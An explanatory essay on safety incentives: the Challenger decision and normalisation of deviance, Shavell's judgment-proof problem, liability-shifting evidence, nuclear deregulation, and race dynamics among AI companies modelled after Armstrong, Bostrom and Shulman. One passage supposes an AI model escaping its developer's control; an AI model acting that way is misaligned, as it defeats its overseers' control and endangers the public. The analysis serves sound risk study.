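Over several years, space shuttles returned with O-rings that hot gas had eroded, which the design did not allow for. Engineers documented the damage and discussed it openly. But because each shuttle had come back, they and their managers kept finding grounds to approve the next flight. Later damage then looked normal as long as it resembled damage they had already accepted.

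The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized this reasoning in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut as deep as its full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is extra strength to cover the unexpected in a part that is working as designed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and because nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than on others, nobody could be sure it would stop at a third of the radius on the next flight.

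On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. Thiokol at first advised in writing against any launch below 53°F. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, although their engineers still opposed the launch. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

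The flight records strongly supported the engineers. According to extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown heat damage to the O-rings, but every launch below 61°F had. Challenger's launch was at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any before it. The pattern is hard to see in the flights with damage alone, because a few of them took place in warm weather, but it becomes clear when the undamaged flights are included, since all of those were warm. The Commission published plots with and without the undamaged flights, and found that nobody had carefully analysed the full flight history before the accident.

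Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to a failed joint in the right-hand booster. The joint's second O-ring was a backup for the first, but the cold had stiffened both, so the backup, like CrowdStrike's safeguards, was not independent.

The Rogers Commission and the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch Challenger differently. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. On this account, NASA mainly needed managers who would pass on bad news.

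In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan attributed the launch to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her view that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, and had not decided that the schedule was worth seven lives. Schedule delays and a run of safe landings had reversed the burden of proof, until the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that the launch was unsafe.

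If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because honest and capable successors could drift in the same way. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her view. NASA had redesigned the boosters by then, but Columbia broke up because foam had struck it during launch. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches without destroying one. Still, Thiokol's engineers did not regard launching Challenger in freezing weather as normal, and they said so the night before. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. The Commission's account explains why this last warning failed better than drift does, although drift explains how the joint became acceptable.

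Before the accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that on the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a loss. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a risk as high as 12 per cent per flight, and if the engineers were right, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of achieving it. *Reflections on safety*, by a former spacecraft test engineer, notes that the programme ended with two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

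NASA got prompt feedback from the burned seals, but its managers took it as reassurance. They could not have grounded the shuttle for every anomaly, because complex machines always have some and most turn out to be harmless. Feynman's test was whether engineers completely understood the fault. If they did not, a safe landing did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe.

Barkett and colleagues find similar drift before the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the US and before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

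### The lives that caution costs

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try a new thing until someone has shown it is harmless. Nobody can satisfy that demand, because people discover many of its dangers only by using it. They discover many of its benefits that way too, and lose those benefits if they wait. Wildavsky used the example of a jogger, who is more likely to have a heart attack while running but less likely to have one overall.

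Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 5,000 people before doctors withdrew it. Two more years of testing would reveal the side effect. Waiting would lead to about 2,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented and would avoid 250 on average, so a regulator who wanted to save lives should approve the drug now. She might still prefer to wait, because newspapers would name the people the drug killed, while nobody could identify those who died without it.

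If the side effect would kill 100,000 people, waiting would save 5,000 lives on average and the regulator should wait. Better still, she could first approve the drug for a few thousand patients and watch them closely. Then patients could start to benefit, and doctors might discover the side effect before it killed many people. This works only if the side effect appears quickly. If it takes twenty years, a two-year trial will look reassuring whether or not the drug is safe.

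Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing dangers that people can predict, from resilience, the ability to recover from those they can't. He thought anticipation made sense for likely dangers that people already knew how to prevent. For the rest, he preferred that a society make many small trials and stay rich and flexible enough to cope with surprises. His argument is strong where the four conditions hold, because small, varied trials keep losses bounded and independent. It is much weaker for losses that are large enough to destroy the means of recovery or that happen everywhere at once.

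Wildavsky's argument also matters when applying the conditions, because doing nothing can cause irreversible losses too, as when someone dies of a treatable disease while a regulator waits. A proposed trial that fails one of the conditions may still be safer than doing nothing, but its designers cannot count on learning from their mistakes in time. They need another reason to think it safe, or a way to make it smaller, slower or easier to undo.

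### Do safeguards build up larger failures?

In *Failure Theory*, Andrew Bosworth, a longtime executive at Meta (formerly Facebook), argues that the more an organisation builds to prevent minor failures, the more capable it becomes of catastrophic ones. His main analogy is climbers roped together on a mountain. If one slips, the others may hold her, but she may also pull them all down.

In an invented example, four climbers each have a 1 per cent chance of slipping. Without a rope, a slip kills only the climber who slips, so the expected number of deaths is 0.04 and the chance that all four die is 1 in 100 million. If they are roped together, the group holds a falling climber four times in five, and otherwise everybody dies. The rope lowers the expected number of deaths to about 0.03 but raises the chance that all four die to about 1 in 127, because the deaths are no longer independent and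 one slip can kill everyone.

This is why Bosworth prefers looser organisations, in which failures are less likely to spread. He still wants to prevent failures, and he says he concentrates on a small number of major mistakes. He also offers a counterexample to his theory. Air travel has become steadily safer, which he attributes partly to regulation and economics and partly to how little aircraft have changed in almost sixty years.

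CrowdStrike's outage fits his theory quite well. The company sent out its files to protect customers from attacks, and its automatic checker gave it a reason to trust each new one. Fast, uniform protection against many small dangers made it possible for millions of machines to fail together. But the company responded with more procedure, adding checks and staged releases.

The Challenger disaster doesn't fit Bosworth's argument well. NASA tolerated O-ring erosion rather than building an elaborate system to prevent it, and the disaster grew out of that unfixed minor failure. Bosworth also writes that catastrophes are almost always chains of minor failures, which is a good reason to fix some of them.

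By his account of Three Mile Island, engineers had installed an unreliable sensor to detect a rare condition, and the operators were so used to false alarms that they ignored a true one. He thinks they would very likely have prevented the accident if there had been no sensor. Barkett and colleagues instead blame the staff's habit, over many years, of working around minor faults informally. When a valve stuck open, the operators faced confusing and partly contradictory readings that their training had not covered. On that account, the plant had too little discipline about small failures.

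Both accounts may be partly true, because some safeguards give operators more to monitor and others don't. An unreliable alarm adds a signal for operators to interpret, and they may learn to ignore it. A redesigned booster joint removes a path for burning gas without adding to what the crew has to watch.

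## Does a firm that can easily be replaced spend less on safety?

A start-up that runs out of money often hands everything it owns to a specialist, who sells it and divides the proceeds among the start-up's creditors. Lawyers call this an assignment for the benefit of creditors. *The Undertakers of Silicon Valley* (Daub, 2018) describes Sherwood Partners, a firm that has wound up about a thousand companies, including the delivery company Kozmo.com and the smartwatch maker Pebble.

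Sherwood keeps the patents in a large database, and a sister company looks for new uses for them. Other tenants in the start-up's building may take the swivel chairs and the ping-pong table. A larger company sometimes buys a failing start-up mainly to hire a few of its engineers, but it won't hire the receptionist. Employees who accepted low pay in return for shares are left with worthless shares. A lawyer told Daub that these employees don't sue because they don't want the industry to blacklist them. Investors mostly forgive the founder, since a 24-year-old who has failed once has time to start another company and make them rich.

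Daub was writing about companies that had run out of money, not companies that had hurt people. If a start-up ran out of money, anyone it had injured would join its other creditors, and lenders who had taken its assets as security would usually be paid first. Suppose the invented battery company whose fire damaged a town had borrowed $15 million from a bank, with its assets as security. The bank would take $15 million of the company's $20 million, and the town would get $5 million.

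### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the damage it could cause, so even if a court orders it to pay in full, victims can collect only what it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this makes the firm take less care to prevent accidents. A firm with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability the same as a possible $30,000 one, because either would take everything it has.

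Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by Δp, and an accident would do damage D. On average the precaution prevents damage of Δp × D, so it is worth buying for society if

c < Δp × D.

A firm with assets A can lose no more than A, however much damage it does. The precaution is therefore worth buying for the firm only if

c < Δp × min(D, A),

where min(D, A) is the smaller of the damage and the assets.

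In this example with invented numbers, an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and a $20 million precaution would lower its probability by 0.05 percentage points. The second column of the table gives the precaution's average value to society and to firms of different sizes. The third column repeats the calculation for an accident a hundred times as bad.

| Who is deciding | Value of the precaution if damage is $100 billion | Value if damage is $10 trillion |
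|---|---|---|
| Society | $50 million | $5 billion |
| A firm worth $2 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| A firm worth $50 billion | $25 million | $25 million |
| A firm worth $1 trillion | $50 million | $500 million |

Society should buy the $20 million precaution. A firm gains 0.05 per cent of its own value from it, so the firm worth $2 billion would gain only $1 million and declines, while the firm worth $50 billion would gain $25 million and buys it. The gain covers the cost only for firms worth at least $40 billion. Even the $50 billion firm is less careful than it should be, because it would refuse the precaution at a cost of $30 million, when society should still buy it.

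Real firms can usually choose how much to spend on safety instead of accepting or refusing one precaution. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell uses a model in which a person spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though by less and less. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × D, where D is the harm an accident causes. The person instead minimises x + p(x) × min(D, A), because she can't pay more than her assets, A. She adds care until another dollar of it would save her less than a dollar in expected payments, so if her assets are less than D, the fewer she has, the sooner she stops. In the 1986 version, someone with few enough assets takes no care at all.

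The same limit affects whether a firm does something dangerous at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. It might build the plant only because it can't lose more than $100 million, and then spend too little on running it safely.

How much harm this does depends on the legal rule. The calculations above assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking care removes its liability entirely instead of making it less likely. Suppose the invented accident has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening without the precaution and a 0.05 per cent chance with it. For a firm worth $30 billion, strict liability makes the precaution worth $15 million, which is less than its $20 million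 cost. Under negligence, the firm would face an average payment of $30 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so it would buy the precaution. The $2 billion firm would still refuse, because its average payment without the precaution would be only $2 million. A negligence rule also requires a court to decide what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when there is no agreement in the field on the right precautions.

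Replaceable firms tend to have low values of A. If a rival can easily copy what a company does, the company can't charge much more than its costs, so its owners have little future profit to lose. Its staff also have little to lose if other companies will hire them. There are exceptions, because some firms are very profitable even though their customers could leave at any time.

### What changes when the company is worth a trillion dollars

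Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month.

By Shavell's reasoning, a company that valuable should be as careful about a $100 billion accident as society would want, if its owners would have to pay for it. A start-up worth $2 billion with a similar AI model would have a fiftieth as much reason to prevent the same accident. So the judgment-proof problem is more of a reason to worry about small AI developers than about the largest ones, at least for accidents of this size.

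For larger accidents, even the biggest companies are judgment-proof. The table's trillion-dollar firm would spend at most $500 million on a precaution worth $5 billion to society. A firm worth $1.76 trillion would spend up to $880 million on the same precaution, so a fall in its value to $1 trillion would remove more than two-fifths of its financial reason to take care, even if its technology stayed the same. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Courts could not award damages after an existential catastrophe. Executives have other reasons to avoid one, including their own survival, but those reasons don't depend on what their company is worth.

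A company's market value is also a better guide to what its shareholders could lose than to what victims could collect. Most of the value of a fast-growing company is investors' estimate of its future profits. If an accident drove away its customers, that value could disappear before a court awarded any damages. The shareholders would have had good reason to want more care, but the victims might be left with only some computers, cash and patents to divide.

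A rich company may also be able to avoid risking most of its wealth by putting its dangerous work in a separate company that owns very little.

### Do companies move dangerous work to firms that can't pay?

If a factory uses a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later, its owner could hire a small contractor to handle it. By the time workers fall ill, the contractor may have closed, and if it hasn't, it will have little money to pay them. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in how quickly small firms entered US industries between 1967 and 1980. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s had given large companies more reason to shed hazardous work. They linked these changes to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that companies shedding such work may be a significant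 problem.

Small firms can enter an industry for ordinary commercial reasons when liability rises, though, even if they could all pay their debts. Later research also only partly supports the theory. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared pollution releases across US states as their liability laws changed. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, as the theory predicts, but their number had not necessarily grown in response to the laws.

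Small firms aren't always more dangerous. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* separates the size of a workplace from the size of the firm that owns it. Larger workplaces had much lower worker death rates, but among workplaces with fewer than 100 people, those owned by the smallest firms had the lowest rates. An owner who works beside her staff may notice a loose guard rail sooner than a head office would, and she would be the one visiting an injured worker's family, but she might still be careless about a chemical that harms strangers twenty years later.

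A US Supreme Court decision allowed a more direct test. The US Superfund law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million a site. Some polluters can't pay. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and paid a fraction of those amounts.

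When the insolvent polluter was a subsidiary, courts had to decide whether its parent company should pay. In some parts of the country, appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Elsewhere, a parent was usually liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court imposed the narrower rule everywhere. Parents in regions that had used the broader rule could now lose much less if a subsidiary left pollution behind, while little changed for parents in the other regions.

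Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, which had an average of 2.8 plants each. They matched plants with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so that a bad year for one company or chemical would not distort the result. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found no sign that the plants were producing more, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less effort to prevent it.

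The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency. Shavell's model predicts this, since a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. Executives' pay also seems to have mattered, because the increase came mainly from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile.

This is the strongest evidence for the judgment-proof problem described here, because the decision changed what the parent companies could lose without changing the plants. The figures can't be applied to rare explosions, because they concern steady pollution, which managers can adjust by a few per cent a year. But a manager who saves money on a routine hazard because someone else will pay for the damage would probably be tempted to do the same with a rare one, where the saving is just as certain and there may never be any damage to pay for.

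The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study with a much larger figure. Each extra layer of companies between a parent and a plant was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence about cause, since a company may put the plants that already pollute the most under more layers.

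### Firms that are short of money

A firm can also neglect safety because it is short of cash. The owner of a struggling trucking company may know that worn brakes could ruin her and still not have the money to replace them. This is a different problem from having too little to lose. A loan would help her fix the brakes, but it would give a firm that couldn't pay damages anyway no new reason to be careful. Much of the research on finances and safety measures a mixture of the two problems.

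Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially the smaller ones. But according to BYU, Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or below their recent level. For every 10 per cent difference between an airline's results and its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent. An airline just short of its target can perhaps reach it by trimming maintenance, while one far above or below has less to gain from doing so.

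The largest study of workers, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), used injury records that US employers kept between 2002 and 2009. It compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences, such as heavier machinery at some factories. When a firm's debt rose relative to its assets by one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ), its injury rate the next year rose by 5.6 per cent of the average. The rate of injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work rose by slightly more.

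Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety, because heavy debt might be a sign of bad management, which would cause injuries too. The events were a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the 2007–08 financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would lower a firm's injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent of the average rate. They acknowledge that any one of these results could have another explanation, but three different hidden causes are unlikely to have produced the same pattern.

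An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. Their own finding is consistent with *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), which found that workplaces became more dangerous after firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs.

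A boom can make even a firm with plenty of money less safe. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries at US metal mines rose substantially when the price of the metal rose, and so did breaches of safety rules. When prices are high, every hour that miners spend on safety instead of digging costs the owner more. But when a mine received extra cash that didn't make digging more profitable, injuries fell. An AI company with customers waiting for its next model might face the same danger as a mine in a boom, because stopping for safety work would be more expensive.

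Most of these accidents hurt employees or customers, and a firm has reasons to protect both. Workers may demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, and passengers may choose another airline. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firm value was about 6.1 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in injury rates. People who live near a chemical plant can't ask for higher wages or stop buying its products, so firms that cut back on worker safety when money is short may well cut more where only outsiders would be hurt. None of these studies measured that directly.

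### Making sure that the firm could pay

A government could address the judgment-proof problem by letting companies do dangerous work only if they have a minimum level of assets. An owner with more to lose will think harder both about entering the business and about running it safely.

But a minimum asset requirement also excludes firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose average losses would be only about $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. A company might be willing to cover that $100,000 but not have the $2 million that the government requires. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full damage. If it equalled the full damage, lowering it slightly would admit some firms that ought to operate, and they would be nearly as careful as firms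 that could pay for everything. A minimum that covered the full damage from a $10 trillion accident would exclude every company in the world.

Compulsory insurance lets a firm operate without owning enough to cover an accident. Take the invented $100 billion accident again, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, or half that with the precaution. If the law required the $2 billion firm to insure against the full damage, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The firm would now save $50 million by spending $20 million, so it would take the precaution. If its business couldn't earn enough to cover both the premium and the precaution, the firm would close, which is the right result for a business that does more damage on average than it is worth.

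This depends on the insurer being able to see how careful the firm is. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it is harder to find out how well a reactor's owner trains its operators. If the insurer can't tell, it must charge the same premium whether or not the firm is careful. The $2 billion firm then saves nothing by taking the precaution. The $50 billion firm, which would have taken it without insurance to protect its own assets, now has no financial reason to. Compulsory insurance can therefore make firms less careful than no insurance. Shavell concludes that requiring minimum assets may work better when insurers can't see how careful firms are.

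Firms that could go bankrupt usually won't buy full insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. For someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of damage, that part is 70%.

The government also can't assume that anyone will sell the insurance. US law required hazardous-waste sites to carry insurance or pass financial tests, but *Meeting the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act's Liability Requirements* (Lanahan, 1988) found that the commercial companies running the sites could not get insurance against environmental damage. Insurers also have limited assets. An insurer with $30 billion can't honour a $100 billion policy, so the policy would move the judgment-proof problem to the insurer. Partly because of this, countries that use nuclear power have special liability rules. In the US, for example, reactor owners must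 share the cost of one another's accidents. Some legal scholars have proposed adapting such rules for AI.

Shavell considers other ways to make more money available for damages or to rely less on damages. Courts can make a parent company or a lender pay for a firm's accidents, which gives someone richer a reason to supervise the firm. The state can threaten managers with prison, which deters even people with no money. A regulator can also require precautions directly, but it needs to know which ones to require. The firm still doesn't pay for the damage that remains, so too many firms may enter the business. He thinks some combination would probably be best.

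Shavell thinks that requiring a firm to hold assets or insurance tends to do more harm than good when the firm mainly endangers its own customers and they understand the risk, because they can pay less or refuse to buy. The case for these requirements is strongest when the loss falls on people other than the firm and its customers.

### When the threat of closing makes a firm careful

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities whose prices the state regulated to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money quickly. Other power stations could supply the electricity instead whenever the new owners' reactors stopped.

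Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities transferred nuclear reactors to other owners. She compared these reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after each transfer. In an earlier version, part of *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated that the transfers reduced unplanned power changes by 17 per cent, fires by 46 per cent and serious enforcement actions by 35 per cent. Workers also received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because these events are rare, but she could rule out even moderate increases. The transferred reactors also produced more electricity, so the improvement in safety was larger per unit of electricity.

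Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money. A running reactor makes electricity cheaply and sells it at a price set by more expensive coal and gas plants, so each day of a shutdown costs its owner a lot of profit. A regulated utility could pass some of that cost on to its customers. In an invented example, a reactor earns $1 million a day and a fault would close it for 60 days. A competitive owner would lose $60 million, while a utility that could recover $50 million from its customers would lose $10 million. Maintenance that made the fault 20 percentage points less likely would be worth $12 million to the competitive owner but only $2 million to the utility.

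*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* disputes the size of the improvement. After correcting what it describes as problems in the data and methods of such studies, it finds a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which is not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are left out. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak. It is still a fair reply to the critics, who predicted that safety would get worse, because neither study found that it did.

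Neither study could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that this risk rises and falls with the smaller events she counted. She also warns that her result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She adds that it may not hold for a plant about to shut for good, because the owner has little future profit to protect.

A threat of closure can partly solve the judgment-proof problem, even though a firm can't lose more than it has. The invented $2 billion firm refused the $20 million precaution because it was worth only $1 million to the firm. Suppose the precaution also prevents small leaks, and a regulator who finds a leak will close the plant, at a cost to the firm of $500 million. If the precaution makes such a closure 5 percentage points less likely, it is worth another $25 million, and the firm will buy it. The regulator is penalising a lesser event that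 happens often enough to affect the firm's budget and costs little enough for the firm to pay, whereas the firm could not pay for a $100 billion disaster.

Penalising a firm before a disaster requires warning signs that the regulator can see. If a plant can go from perfect inspections to an explosion, the regulator has nothing to penalise in advance. Such penalties also give the firm a reason to hide leaks. Hausman chose her measures partly because they are hard to fake, since a reactor's operator can't hide a sudden loss of power to the grid. A software company could more easily avoid reporting a fault that only its own engineers had seen.

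### When nobody can afford to close the firm

A regulator may also be unwilling to close a firm because too many people depend on it, as they do on a very large bank. The managers of such a bank know that a government may rescue it to keep payments and lending going.

Suppose a bank has $5 billion of its shareholders' money and a great deal more from depositors and lenders. It can make safe loans that earn $1 billion, or risky ones that have a 90 per cent chance of earning $2 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 billion. On average the risky loans lose $200 million. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $5 billion, so on average they would gain $1.3 billion from the risky loans, more than the $1 billion from the safe ones.

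The lenders would lose the other $15 billion if the loans went bad, or $1.5 billion on average, so they would normally charge the bank that much more for its money. The risky loans would then lose money for the shareholders too. If the government has promised to repay depositors and everyone expects it to rescue the lenders, nobody charges the bank for the risk, and its shareholders prefer the loans that are worse for everyone else. Shavell notes that economists have made this argument about government deposit insurance whose price doesn't depend on a bank's risk, and that it is one reason to require banks to hold more of their shareholders' money.

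Being hard to replace can therefore weaken care as much as being easy to replace does. A judgment-proof start-up leaves other people to pay for its accidents because it has too little money, and a bank that expects a rescue does so because the government is afraid to let it fail. In Shavell's formula, care depends on how much the owners would actually lose. Shareholders in a trillion-dollar AI company would have $100 billion at risk instead of $1 trillion if a government would rescue the company after an accident and leave them with nine-tenths of their stake.

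A regulator's threat to close a firm is more credible if other firms can do its work, and more effective if the owners have a lot of future profit to lose. The competitive reactors met both conditions, since other power stations could supply their customers and a running reactor was worth a great deal. Customers can apply some of the same pressure by leaving when they see a danger. Being easy to replace makes a firm less careful when it is worth little, the danger is invisible until it does serious harm, and the people in charge can start again somewhere else.

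## Is "someone else will build it anyway" a good reason to take a risk?

An engineer at an AI company thinks its next model is dangerous and wants to delay it. Her manager agrees about the danger but says a less careful rival is weeks away from finishing a similar model. If they wait, he says, the world will get the rival's model instead of theirs. He believes holding back would make an accident more likely. He isn't counting on other people to pay for one, as the owners of a judgment-proof firm do.

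Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a version of this argument for building a technology that worries him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called building it too fast reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he helped found Anthropic because he thought a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

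Others make the argument about countries. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### Replacing a rival or joining it

Suppose a careful company's model would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's would have a 3 per cent chance. With these invented numbers, whether the careful company should build depends on what the rival would do:

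| What the rival would do | Total risk if the careful company holds back | Total risk if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build only if the careful company doesn't, with 90% probability | 2.7% | 2% |
| Build only if the careful company doesn't, with 50% probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Build in any case | 3% | 4.9% |

In the first row, the manager is right. In the second, the rival is too unlikely to step in, and holding back is safer. If the careful company's risk is r, the rival's is R, and the rival steps in with probability q, building is safer only if

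r < q × R.

Here q would have to be more than two-thirds. The manager therefore needs more than the possibility that someone else will build the model.

In the third row, the careful company adds its model to the rival's instead of replacing it. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9 per cent. This row most closely resembles the frontier AI industry, because several companies already build and sell similar models. The manager's argument gets weaker as he becomes surer that his rival will build a model regardless of what he does, because his own model would then add to the risk.

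Independence is a reasonable assumption if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, since each model is another chance for that to happen. It is less reasonable for misuse, because if criminals can already use the rival's model to design a weapon, a second, equally useful model may add little risk.

The manager's estimates are also open to doubt, because he wants to build. His counterpart at the rival may believe that her company's risk is 2 per cent and his is 3 per cent. They can't both be right, but each will see the other's recklessness as a reason to go ahead.

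Holding back could also give researchers more time to reduce the risk. If it delayed the first model by a year, and researchers used that year to reduce the rival's risk from 3 to 2 per cent, the figure in the first row would fall from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent, and holding back would be the safer choice.

Amodei's case for Anthropic is that it tries to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, so his case doesn't depend on Anthropic replacing them. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the third row, the careful company's entry would leave the total unchanged only if it reduced its rival's risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Amodei's account is some evidence that Anthropic influences its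 rivals, but it doesn't show that the influence is that large.

He also acknowledges that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. If the rival hurried to keep up and its risk rose to 4 per cent, the total risk would be 5.9 per cent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best of those practices are far from adequate.

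### How a race makes careful people less careful

The careful company's risk was fixed at 2 per cent in the table, but a company that fears losing may cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

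Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams therefore stop cutting when

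(s × e)/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n),

or choose complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to an invented case in which μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
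| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 would lower the risk with five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

Knowing how capable the teams are also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk to go faster. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it were any more cautious, the second team would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

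Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

These percentages come from a model in which only one team builds an AI, precautions always slow a team down, and nobody can enforce an agreement, so they are not forecasts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally.

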